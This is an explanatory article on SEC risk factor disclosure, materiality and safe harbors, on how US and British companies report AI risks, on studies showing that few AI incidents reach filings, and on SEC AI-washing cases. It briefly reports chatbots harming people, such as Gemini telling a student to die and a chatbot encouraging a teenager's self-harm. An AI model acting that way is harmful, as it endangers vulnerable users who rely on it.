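# SEC risk factor disclosure and how public companies report AI risks

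## What the risk factor rule requires

In the United States, companies that sell securities to the public must describe the risks that could hurt an investment in them. They do so under the heading "Risk Factors" in their annual reports and in the prospectuses they give to buyers of new shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, writes the rule for this section and can bring cases over misleading statements in it. The rule covers every industry and mentions no technology by name. Companies warn about artificial intelligence (AI) in this section because their managers and lawyers decided that the subject could matter to investors or that a warning might help in court.

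### Who files what

The rule belongs to Regulation S-K, the SEC's requirements for what public companies disclose outside their financial statements. Four SEC forms matter most here:

- Form S-1 is the registration statement that a company files before it first sells shares to the public. It contains the prospectus, risk factors included.
- Form 10-K is the annual report. Its Item 1A holds the risk factors.
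- Form 10-Q is the quarterly report, which updates the 10-K for material developments.
- Form 8-K reports certain events soon after they happen, among them a major contract, a change of control and, under a rule from 2023, a material cybersecurity incident.

A company has to file annual and quarterly reports if it lists securities on an exchange, if enough people hold its shares, or if it has completed a registered public offering. A private company that meets none of these conditions does not have to file them, regardless of its size or what its products can do. In 2024, 5,976 companies reported on the SEC's domestic forms, down from 6,996 in 2004, according to *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the agency's proposal to regroup public companies by size.

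Many of the companies that file are "smaller reporting companies". According to the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), these companies need not give risk factors in their 10-K or 10-Q. The exemption does not extend to a prospectus. A company qualifies if its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, is under $250 million, or if its revenue is under $100 million and its float is under $700 million.

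### Item 105

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, reproduced in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, requires a company to disclose the material factors that make its securities "speculative or risky". The company must organize these factors logically under headings and give each one a subcaption that describes the risk. In practice, the subcaption is often a full sentence, such as "Errors in our AI system could expose us to lawsuits." The company must then explain, concisely and in plain English, how the risk affects the company or the securities.

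Item 105 discourages generic risks that any company could list. A company that includes them must put them last, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the risk factor discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must also put a bulleted or numbered summary of at most two pages near the front of the document.

Item 105 leaves other details to the company. In 2020 the SEC considered requiring companies to rank their risks or explain what management does about generic ones, but it adopted neither requirement. It also turned down a request to require a discussion of cybersecurity. Item 105 doesn't require a probability or a dollar figure either. An investor can therefore read a compliant warning about an AI failure without learning whether the company thinks it likely, what it would cost, or whether anyone is working to prevent it.

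Risk factor disclosures were originally meant to be short. Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault (2026), in *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling*, trace the rule to SEC guidance from 1964, which advised sellers of speculative securities to put a few short paragraphs about the main risks in their prospectuses. The SEC made this a requirement for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, who voted for the 2005 extension as a commissioner, recalls in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night".

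One study that the SEC cited in 2020 found that risk factor sections grew by over 50 percent in word count between 2006 and 2014, while other sections of the 10-K grew by about 10 percent. The SEC responded by requiring companies to disclose "material" risk factors instead of the "most significant" ones, hoping to get fewer generic warnings and perhaps shorter sections. Some commenters predicted that the new word would make little difference, and they were right about length. Companies in the S&P 500 averaged just over 12 pages of risk factors in 2020 and nearly 14 in 2024, according to figures from Deloitte and the University of Southern California in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026).

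### When a risk is material

The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over a proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before a vote. A fact omitted from a proxy statement is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's choice of how to vote. The Court also described such a fact as one that a reasonable investor would have seen as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

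*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to people who buy and sell shares, and dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied that it was in merger talks when it was. It argued that such talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that argument and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing its probability and its magnitude in light of everything the company does.

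An invented company shows what the weighing involves. Suppose it sells a single product, an AI system that reads medical scans. It earns $60 million a year and has $200 million in cash and insurance. Its engineers see a 2 percent chance that in the coming year the system will misread thousands of scans, at a cost to the company of $300 million. They also see a 40 percent chance of an outage that would cost $5 million in refunds. Multiplying each probability by its loss gives the expected loss:

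- Misread scans: 0.02 × $300 million = $6 million
- Outage: 0.40 × $5 million = $2 million

On these figures, the rare failure has three times the expected cost of the likely one, though both amounts are small beside $60 million in profit. The misread scans have the same expected cost as a certain bill for $6 million. But the bill would take a tenth of one year's profit, while the misread scans would cost more than everything the company has to pay with and could wipe out its shareholders. The 2 percent chance also covers only one year. If it stays the same each year, someone who keeps the shares for ten years faces a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A reasonable investor would very probably want to know about this risk.

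If a company that earns $50 billion a year sold the same product, the probability and the loss would be the same, but $300 million would be 0.6 percent of its annual profit, and the risk might well be immaterial.

The outage is harder to judge. Investors may not care about $5 million in refunds, but they might care if the outage would convince hospitals that the company's only product is unreliable, because the $5 million doesn't include that harm.

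The 2 percent figure is also uncertain, because a new kind of AI failure has no history of losses. The true figure could as easily be 0.2 percent, which would cut the expected loss to $600,000, well below that of the outage. Still, companies cannot just wait for better numbers. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports of a drug's side effects can be material even when there are too few to be statistically significant.

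Harm to anyone other than investors counts in this calculation only to the extent that it causes the company losses. If the misread scans did $2 billion of damage to patients and the company paid $300 million of it, the company would weigh a loss of $300 million. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group with members in finance, business, law and academia, recommends in *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) that the SEC make this explicit with guidance limiting materiality to matters that may affect a company's economic value. Companies would then not have to consider effects that are socially or politically important but don't affect financial value. According to Bloomberg Government, As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, told the SEC that information a company considers irrelevant can matter to certain investors or become material later.

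### Why lawyers over-warn

If companies disclosed only what passed this test, the sections would probably be shorter. But a warning is also a defense against lawsuits.

Judges created part of that defense. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a court can dismiss a claim that a hopeful forecast misled investors if the same document contained specific enough warnings about what could go wrong. In *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), for instance, a federal appeals court rejected the claims of people who bought bonds in the Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus included lengthy warnings that the casino might not earn enough to pay them.

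Congress added a statutory version of the judges' doctrine in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The act's safe harbor protects companies from private suits over forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts. A company qualifies if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and includes "meaningful" cautionary language about what could make the outcome differ. It is also protected if the plaintiff fails to prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false. The safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings, so a company selling shares to the public for the first time has to rely on the judges' doctrine and on thorough disclosure.

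Companies therefore have an incentive to include too many warnings, because a needless one only adds a paragraph while a missing one may lead to a lawsuit. Eth and Greer (2024), in *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors*, write that many companies add pages of risk factors because they believe this reduces their exposure to litigation. The lawyer Eric Juergens, speaking to Bloomberg Government, compared the warnings to "a free insurance policy". The behavior of exempt companies is perhaps better evidence than lawyers' comments. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that many smaller reporting companies publish risk factors voluntarily because these may help in litigation.

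In principle, the safe harbor's requirement that warnings be "meaningful" should push companies to write specific ones, but it can also lead them to label generic risks as specific. During the 2020 rulemaking, one commenter feared that companies would do this because courts would not treat a warning under the heading "General Risk Factors" as meaningful. The SEC replied that the caption alone should not affect the safe harbor. The protection that warnings give is also limited, since a company can be sued over the warning itself if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility.

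### The 2026 reform ideas

Atkins, now the SEC's chair, blames the length of risk factors more on this defensive habit than on Item 105. In January 2026, he opened a review of all of Regulation S-K with *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. At a law school symposium in Dallas on February 17, he called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and suggested two ideas, depending on the section's purpose.

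If the purpose of risk factor disclosure is to inform investors, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that most companies share, such as new legislation, geopolitical trouble and natural disasters. Annual reports would refer to the list and add risks specific to the company. If the purpose is legal defense, the SEC could create a new safe harbor protecting companies from liability under some or all of the anti-fraud rules when they leave out the effects of publicized events that are likely to affect most companies. Atkins's examples did not include AI, but a general warning that AI may disrupt an industry would fit on the common list, and the safe harbor might protect a company that left it out.

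Companies and their advisers mostly favored more protection. In comments that Bloomberg Government collected, the US Chamber of Commerce backed a safe harbor for events that affect most companies. The law firm Jones Day went further and suggested treating risk factors as management's opinions. An investor would then have to prove that management did not believe what it wrote or left out facts.

Investors agreed that boilerplate is useless but disagreed about how to fix it. CalPERS, the California public pension fund, opposed replacing company-specific disclosure with a common list. Norges Bank Investment Management argued that when many companies share a risk, investors benefit most from knowing how exposed a particular company is and what contingency plans it has. That argument applies with some force to AI. If thousands of companies depend on the same few models, investors already know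 about the shared risk and would learn more from reading what each company uses them for.

The proposed safe harbor drew the sharper criticism. Ormsbee and colleagues, who represent investors in securities suits, point out that Atkins did not define "publicized event" or "most companies", or explain what happens when a common risk threatens one company in an unusual way. They also object to his reference to what keeps management awake, since the test in *TSC* concerns what a reasonable shareholder would want to know. Foley & Lardner, a law firm with less of a stake in suing, also foresees problems. In *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, it expects courts to differ over which events are likely to affect most companies.

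Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and to litigation have to go together. The record since 2020 supports her, as the SEC changed the rule without addressing litigation and the risk factor sections grew. A common list by itself would probably fail to shorten them too. The safe harbor has a better chance, but it would remove some of the liability that gives companies a reason to be candid.

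As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed either change. On November 13 it proposed amendments to Regulation S-K in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (SEC, 2026), but they concern executive pay, and the list of provisions to amend does not include Item 105.

### Who would still have to warn

An SEC proposal from May 2026 could matter more, although it would not change the text of Item 105. It would sort public companies into two main groups, large accelerated filers and everyone else, and give everyone else the accommodations that smaller companies have now. Gibson Dunn notes that these include the exemption from risk factor disclosure. To count as large, a company would need a public float of at least $2 billion, up from $700 million, for two years running. About 80.7 percent of reporting companies would fall below that threshold. The SEC took comments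 until July 20 and had not adopted the proposal by late October.

The SEC defends the threshold by noting that the companies above it account for about 93.5 percent of the market's total public float. Public float is a reasonable measure of how much investors have at stake, but it does not measure how many other people a company's products could harm.

A company would also have to spend 60 months under the reporting rules, up from 12 now, before it could count as large, whatever its float. The SEC expects this five-year "on-ramp" to make a difference for only roughly 1.5 percent of companies. But a developer of the most capable AI models that went public at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of them. It would describe its risks in the prospectus and could then leave them out of its annual reports for about five years, though fear of lawsuits might persuade it to include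 them anyway.

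## What companies report about AI risk, and what they leave out

In 2023, 12 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed AI as a risk in their annual reports, according to the Conference Board, a business research group. The group's figure rose to 58 percent for 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported, then to 72 percent by mid-August 2025 and 83 percent by the end of that year. The warnings spread well beyond technology companies. According to the Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, the number of financial companies disclosing an AI risk rose from 14 in 2023 to 63 in 2025, and the number of health care companies rose from 5 to 47.

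Most of these warnings concern what AI could cost the company. When an AI system harms someone, the company's filings rarely mention it.

### Why the counts differ

Other counts of AI disclosure give very different percentages. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched over 30,000 10-Ks from more than 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies using such a term in their risk factors rose from 4 percent in reports for 2020 to 43 percent in reports for 2024. The Center for Audit Quality found that 448 S&P 500 companies, or 90 percent, mentioned AI in their 10-Ks for 2024, up from 359 the year before.

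The 43 percent, the 90 percent and the Conference Board's 72 percent mostly cover the same reports, because a company whose financial year ends in December files its 2024 report in early 2025. The percentages differ because the researchers used different criteria and samples. CAQ counted any mention of AI in the 10-K, including in a company's description of its own products. The Conference Board counted only companies that disclosed AI as a risk, though its definition of AI included robotics and automation. The Maastricht team also looked at risk factors, but its sample included thousands of small companies, many of which don't have to give risk factors in a 10-K.

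The best count for the 2026 filing season is in Deloitte's *Disclosure Trends From the 2025 Reporting Season* (2026), which covers the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 10-Ks filed between March 2025 and March 2026, 95 percent of these companies mentioned AI, up from 84 percent a year earlier. Of those that mentioned it, 88 percent did so in their risk factors, which is about 84 percent of all the companies (0.95 × 0.88), compared with about 80 percent the year before. Growth among the largest companies is nearly over because few have yet to make the disclosure.

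| Source | Companies | Annual reports | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All 10-K filers | For 2024 | AI term in risk factors | 43% |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | Available by August 15, 2025 | AI as a material risk | 72% |
| CAQ | S&P 500 | For 2024 | Any mention of AI | 90% |
| Deloitte | Fortune 500 | Filed March 2025 to March 2026 | AI term in risk factors | About 84% |
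| Deloitte | Fortune 500 | Filed March 2025 to March 2026 | Any mention of AI | 95% |

### What the warnings cover

In the Conference Board's August 2025 count, 38 percent of S&P 500 companies cited reputation, the most common concern. They worried about AI projects that fail to deliver, chatbots that give customers wrong or offensive answers, and leaks of private data. Twenty percent cited cybersecurity, because AI gives hackers better tools and companies more systems to defend. Fewer wrote about changing regulation (41 companies) or intellectual property (24), including disputes over AI training data.

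Counts of companies that disclose a particular AI risk are less reliable than counts of companies that mention AI at all, because the risk counts depend on how researchers classify the text. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* describes a study by the Autonomy Institute, a think tank, in which two in five companies disclosed cyber threats from AI. That is twice the Conference Board's figure for the same index and year.

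The Maastricht team read a smaller sample more closely, hand-coding 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 reports of 50 companies. The sample consisted of the 10 largest US technology companies, 20 companies selected at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI in their risk factors for the first time but did not mention it in the section that describes their business. Two researchers labeled each sentence independently and agreed at least 82 percent of the time on each main category.

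Legal risks, such as the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act, came up most often. Competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals or having to spend heavily to keep up, came next. Reputational risks, which led the Conference Board's list, took up the fewest sentences. Both results can be right, since a company may cover damage to its brand in one sentence and regulation in ten.

Companies also wrote about harms to other people. They most often mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and privacy breaches. About 30 percent of the companies in the technology and random groups mentioned discrimination or toxic content. But the large technology companies tended to attribute such harms to misuse by third parties, and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems.

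None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses from AI, its environmental harms, or the pollution of public information with AI-generated content. None mentioned dangerous capabilities either, meaning abilities that could let an AI system cause mass harm, such as deceiving people or developing weapons. Companies outside the sample may have discussed these subjects, and Deloitte found companies discussing effects on the labor market in later filings. But the sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop advanced AI models, so the omission of dangerous capabilities is not just a result of sampling companies that don't develop them.

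In the team's keyword count of all filers, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description, while only 7 percent did the reverse. A company that hardly uses AI can still face real risks from it, such as losing customers to a rival that uses it or being attacked by hackers who do. But over-warning to prevent lawsuits would produce the same pattern, and a keyword count can't distinguish between the two explanations.

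Two filings the team quotes show how much the warnings vary. Meta warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and said it could not assure investors that AI would benefit its business, which almost any company could say. Cognizant, an information technology company, wrote that it takes significant investment to test new AI applications for "security, accuracy, bias, and other variables", and that this work could reduce its profit margins. Cognizant's warning is more specific because it identifies kinds of failure to test for and links the cost of testing to profits, but it names no product, no amount of money and no failure that has occurred.

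### Which incidents reach the filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for failures that had occurred, starting with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media-reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It held 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026, and they matched 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies. Most of the rest involved private companies, individuals, or organizations that they could not identify with confidence.

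For each of the 307 incidents, they searched the company's 8-Ks, 10-Qs and 10-Ks from the following 12 months for the system involved, the type of technology and the type of harm. They then put the incident in one of four tiers, according to the most informative passage they found:

- Tier 1 (4 incidents): the company identified the incident itself.
- Tier 2 (3 incidents): the company reported a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, but did not describe the incident specifically.
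- Tier 3 (278 incidents): the company discussed the same type of technology or the same type of harm in general terms.
- Tier 4 (22 incidents): they found nothing related.

Only the 7 incidents in the first two tiers, or 2.3 percent, received what Chincholikar and Chawla call substantive disclosure.

Tier 3 makes the filings look more informative than they are. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself. A warning from the company that chatbots might infringe copyrights would match the technology, and a warning that its video recommendations might harm minors would match the harm. Either would put the incident in tier 3, though an investor would learn little from it about a chatbot that endangers teenagers. Only 84 of the 278 tier 3 incidents had language that matched both the technology and the harm. The other 194, plus the 22 incidents with no related language, make 216, or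 70 percent of the total, for which the filings contained at most a loosely related warning.

Most of the incidents that companies disclosed in their filings had cost them money or brought them legal trouble. Zillow, an online real estate company, reported a loss of about $304 million as it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment related to the suspension and restructuring of Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. Companies have to report losses of this size in their accounts whether or not AI caused them. Other incidents surfaced through legal proceedings, such as federal investigations of Tesla. Companies made no substantive disclosure of any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

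This is roughly what the materiality test would predict, but seven cases are too few to establish what makes a company disclose or whether worse incidents are more likely to be disclosed. Companies made substantive disclosures about 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least serious ones, but even a threefold difference in disclosure rates would probably not be detectable in a sample this size.

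The main result is better supported. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in tiers 3 and 4 and found no substantive disclosure that their searches had missed. A second coder disagreed with all three tier 2 classifications, but resolving those disagreements differently would only reduce the number of incidents with substantive disclosure from seven to five. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but even when the five companies with the most incidents are excluded, 92.5 percent of the remaining incidents lacked substantive disclosure.

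The database depends on media coverage and misses failures that never became public, so the 2.3 percent is not an estimate for all corporate AI incidents. The study did not cover earnings calls or press releases, where some companies may have discussed an incident. Chincholikar and Chawla do not find that any of the incidents was material or that any company broke a rule. Form 8-K has an item for material cybersecurity incidents, but it had no equivalent for AI incidents during the period they studied.

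### Which harms companies warn about

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents and found that in half of them, the company that provided or used the AI system had not disclosed the type of risk involved beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Earlier disclosures matter because a company might have less reason to report an incident if it had already warned investors about that kind of harm. The incidents were drawn from 9,001 in three databases and included only those for which a company involved had an annual report on file with the SEC beforehand and filed another annual or quarterly report afterwards. The study used AI models to sort both the incidents and the companies' risk factors into 24 types of risk.

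Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Alphabet's risk factors covered in the filings before and after the incident. Changes to its search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but the risk factors in neither filing covered that type of harm.

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, which include malfunctions, false outputs and security weaknesses. They did so for only 2 percent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. Chance does not explain the gap. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year, prior warnings covered an average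 of 29 percent of social harms, compared with 1 percent in the real data.

Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. A person whose private data leaks may be able to sue or complain to a regulator, which turns the harm into a cost for the company. When false information spreads through a whole society, usually no one has a claim. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers did not measure costs, so they can't rule out that some of the social harms threatened a company's finances and that the company failed to disclose them.

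Company size may matter too. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents, while Amazon had done so before only about 5 percent (8 of 150). An injury in an Amazon warehouse is serious for the worker, but its cost is tiny relative to the company's revenue, so it may well be immaterial to investors.

Coverage has improved quickly. Companies had never disclosed the risk type for 68 percent of incidents in 2022, but that share fell to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped groups of people, the share fell from 85 percent before 2024 to 3 percent since then. For social system harms, it barely changed, from 99 to 96 percent.

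These figures are based on a lenient standard, because a single general sentence about a type of risk counts as disclosure. Companies also usually add little after the risk materializes. For 845 incidents, the company had a matching warning both before and after. It left the passage unchanged in 45 percent of these cases, and in another 44 percent it edited the text without adding anything about that risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent, which is close to what Chincholikar and Chawla found. The forms meant for prompt news, the 8-K and its foreign equivalent, the 6-K, also contain little about AI risk. Of the 9,974 passages mentioning AI that the researchers found in these filings, only 231 disclosed a type of AI risk.

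Even this larger study covers only companies that file with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents the researchers first collected, 6,771 did not involve any such company. OpenAI, which the study excludes as a private company, was connected to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### British annual reports

Companies in the United Kingdom write about AI in much the same way, although a different law, the Companies Act 2006, requires them to describe their "principal risks and uncertainties". Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used an AI model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, which is close to the Maastricht figure for US companies.

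Jaworski and Sutton also graded how informative the passages are. The lowest grade is boilerplate, such as a statement that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business. A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as regulation, but doesn't detail how the harm would occur or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage must describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

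By this standard, 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports had substantive disclosure of AI risk. Of the 643 reports that mentioned such a risk, 67 were substantive and most of the others were moderate. The 4.3 percent probably understates how many reports contain some useful detail, because each report received the grade that most of its passages had. A report with one detailed passage and three vaguer ones counted as moderate. The line between moderate and substantive is also a matter of judgment, and only one person labeled the passages used to check the model.

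The number of reports that mention AI risk has grown several times over since 2023, but the share that are substantive has stayed at about a tenth each year. That trend is more reliable than the exact figure. Companies that started warning about AI recently have been about as vague as those that started earlier.

Jaworski and Sutton suggest possible reasons. Companies may not yet have the expertise to be specific, they may fear liability or a bad reaction from investors, or annual reports may encourage cautious language. The similarity between the two countries suggests that Item 105 and American shareholder suits are not the only causes.

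The British reports also almost never described harm that had already occurred. The model flagged possible AI incidents in seven of the 9,821 reports. Jaworski and Sutton read the flagged passages and found real incidents in four of the reports.

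## How AI statements are policed: SEC enforcement and shareholder suits

A company can mislead investors about AI by exaggerating what its technology can do or by saying too little about the risks. The SEC's AI cases since 2024 have punished exaggerated claims, a practice known as AI washing. These cases are easier to prove because investigators can check whether a product does what the company claimed. Leaving a failure out of a filing, by contrast, may not be unlawful. Courts and the SEC have penalized stale or incomplete warnings, but the leading cases concern leaked data and hacking rather than AI.

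### The first AI washing cases

In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies and trends would succeed. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024), Delphia admitted in 2021 that it was not using client data, but its false statements continued until 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found both claims false.

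The June 2024 case against Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment startup Joonko, had less to do with AI. The SEC's enforcement director at the time called it "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords". Joonko said it used AI to find job candidates from underrepresented groups, but the SEC alleged that Raz lied about how many customers and candidates Joonko had and how much it earned. Raz allegedly raised at least $21 million this way and forged bank statements when an investor became suspicious.

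In October 2024, the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, its owner Itai Liptz and a board member, Clifford Boro. They had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors for a supposedly AI-driven trading platform. The trading application did not exist, and the programmers Rimar boasted of worked for overseas companies it did not own, according to Debevoise's *SEC Announces Settled Charges Against Rimar Capital Entities and Owner* (2024). The SEC charged Boro under provisions that require only negligence, alleging that a reasonably careful board member should have known the statements were false.

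### Cases against listed companies

Unlike Delphia, Global Predictions, Joonko and Rimar, which were private, the advertising technology company Kubient filed 10-Ks. It listed on Nasdaq in August 2020, and its main product was an AI system meant to detect fake views of online ads. The SEC alleged in a September 2024 complaint that Kubient's president, Paul Roberts, had employees fabricate reports of tests for two customers who had never supplied any data. Kubient recorded $1.3 million in revenue for this work, about 95 percent of its revenue at the time of the offering, and repeated the figure in its 10-K for 2020.

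An employee who had helped develop the product discovered the problem that December and told the chair of the audit committee. The SEC's *Paul D. Roberts, Joshua A. Weiss, and Grainne M. Coen* (2024) alleges that the chair and the chief financial officer made further false statements instead of correcting the record. Kubient raised about $33 million in two share offerings.

Presto Automation, also listed on Nasdaq, sold a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes two deceptions. Until September 2022, Presto described the speech recognition in its product as its own, though another company owned and ran all of it. Presto then introduced its own version and told investors in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. But workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered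 every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70 percent of orders.

Presto also reported that its system completed over 95 percent of orders without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by the workers abroad. Its executives knew this could mislead people. In January 2023, one complained that Presto was quoting high accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, starting with its 10-K in October 2023.

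In the order, the SEC also faults Presto for having no established process for reviewing its periodic reports, which left nobody formally responsible for their accuracy. Public companies must maintain procedures to ensure that the managers who decide what goes in the filings receive the information that must be disclosed. A company whose engineers know of a serious AI failure but have no way to report it to those managers could have the same problem, even if its marketing is honest.

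In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the private shopping-app company Nate, with a deception much like Presto's. He allegedly raised more than $40 million while telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were doing it by hand.

| Defendant | Filed 10-Ks? | Provisions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | No | Advisers Act 206(2) and 206(4), including the Marketing Rule | $225,000 penalty |
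| Global Predictions | No | Advisers Act 206(2) and 206(4), including the Marketing Rule | $175,000 penalty |
| Joonko's founder | No | Antifraud provisions | SEC sought penalties, repayment and a ban on running public companies |
| Rimar, Liptz and Boro | No | Securities Act 17(a); Exchange Act 10(b) and Rule 10b-5; Advisers Act 206(1) and 206(2) | $310,000 in penalties, $213,611 in repayment and interest, industry bar for Liptz |
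| Three Kubient executives | Yes | Securities Act 17(a); Exchange Act 10(b) and Rule 10b-5; aiding violations of 13(a); misleading auditors | SEC sought penalties, repayment and bans |
| Presto | Yes | Securities Act 17(a)(2); Exchange Act 13(a) and Rules 13a-11 and 13a-15(a) | Order to stop; no fine, partly because of its finances |
| Nate's founder | No | Antifraud provisions | SEC sought penalties, repayment and a ban |

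None of the charges named Item 105. The SEC could still charge a company over a missing risk factor under Section 13(a), which requires public companies to file accurate reports. It used that section against Presto, but for misleading statements in 8-Ks.

The SEC has kept bringing cases against AI startups under its current leadership. In August 2026, it settled with GenesisAI and its founder over alleged misstatements about projected revenue, valuation and customer demand (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). The Justice Department brought the largest recent case against executives of a listed company. In April 2026, prosecutors unsealed a ten-count indictment of the former CEO and CFO of iLearningEngines, which sold an AI platform for corporate training (Debevoise, *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives*, 2026). Information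 Age reported that the company had been worth more than $2 billion and that the two men allegedly faked "virtually all" of its customers and revenue.

### Shareholder suits over AI claims

Investors can also sue for their losses, usually in a class action on behalf of everyone who bought the shares while the price was allegedly inflated. They filed 17 AI-related securities class actions in federal court in 2025, up from seven in 2023, according to Ram's *AI-washing moves from hype to liability*. Holland & Knight (2026) reports several more AI-washing suits filed in 2026.

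Some of these suits have survived early challenges. *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing*, published by Labaton, a firm that represents investors, lists rulings against Sema4, GigaCloud, Upstart and Zillow. Sema4, a health data company, had advertised a platform with "state-of-the-art AI", and the court held that investors could sue over the claim if the platform did not exist or could not do what the company said. Such rulings let the suits continue but do not establish that the companies lied.

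Other suits fail before investors can see any internal documents. The 1995 law that created the safe harbor for forecasts also requires investors' complaints to include facts that strongly suggest the defendants knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Miller & Chevalier (2026), which represented iLearningEngines' former chief executive, announced in March 2026 that a court had permanently dismissed the shareholder suit against him and the other defendants. The court found, among other defects, that the investors had not adequately alleged a misstatement or knowledge of one. Prosecutors unsealed their indictment three weeks later. Unlike investors, prosecutors can compel witnesses and documents before they bring charges, so the dismissal of a shareholder suit is weak evidence that a company was honest.

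### What SEC staff ask for

Most companies that describe AI badly will hear from the SEC's reviewers, not its enforcement lawyers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review every reporting company's filings at least once every three years. Staff in its Division of Corporation Finance read the filings and send a comment letter if something seems unclear, incomplete or inconsistent. The company typically has ten business days to reply. It can revise the filing, promise to change the next one, or argue that no change is needed. The exchange continues until the staff have no more comments, and the SEC later publishes the letters.

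SEC staff have the most influence before an initial public offering, because a company generally cannot sell its shares until it has resolved their comments. When they review an annual report, they often ask only for better disclosure in future filings.

In June 2024, Erik Gerding, then the division's director, said the staff would consider whether a company defines what it means by AI and explains how the technology could improve its results. The company should also describe material AI risks particular to it, focus on its own current or planned uses, and have a reasonable basis for its claims about its prospects. To meet these criteria in 2022, Presto would have had to say who owned its speech recognition and what its 95 percent figure measured.

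SEC staff continued to send targeted comments about AI in 2025, according to Donohue, a lawyer who advises companies on disclosure. But EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) points out that the requests are staff guidance, not a Commission rule. A reviewer can ask a company to replace a vague warning with a specific one, but can't ask it to disclose an immaterial AI failure.

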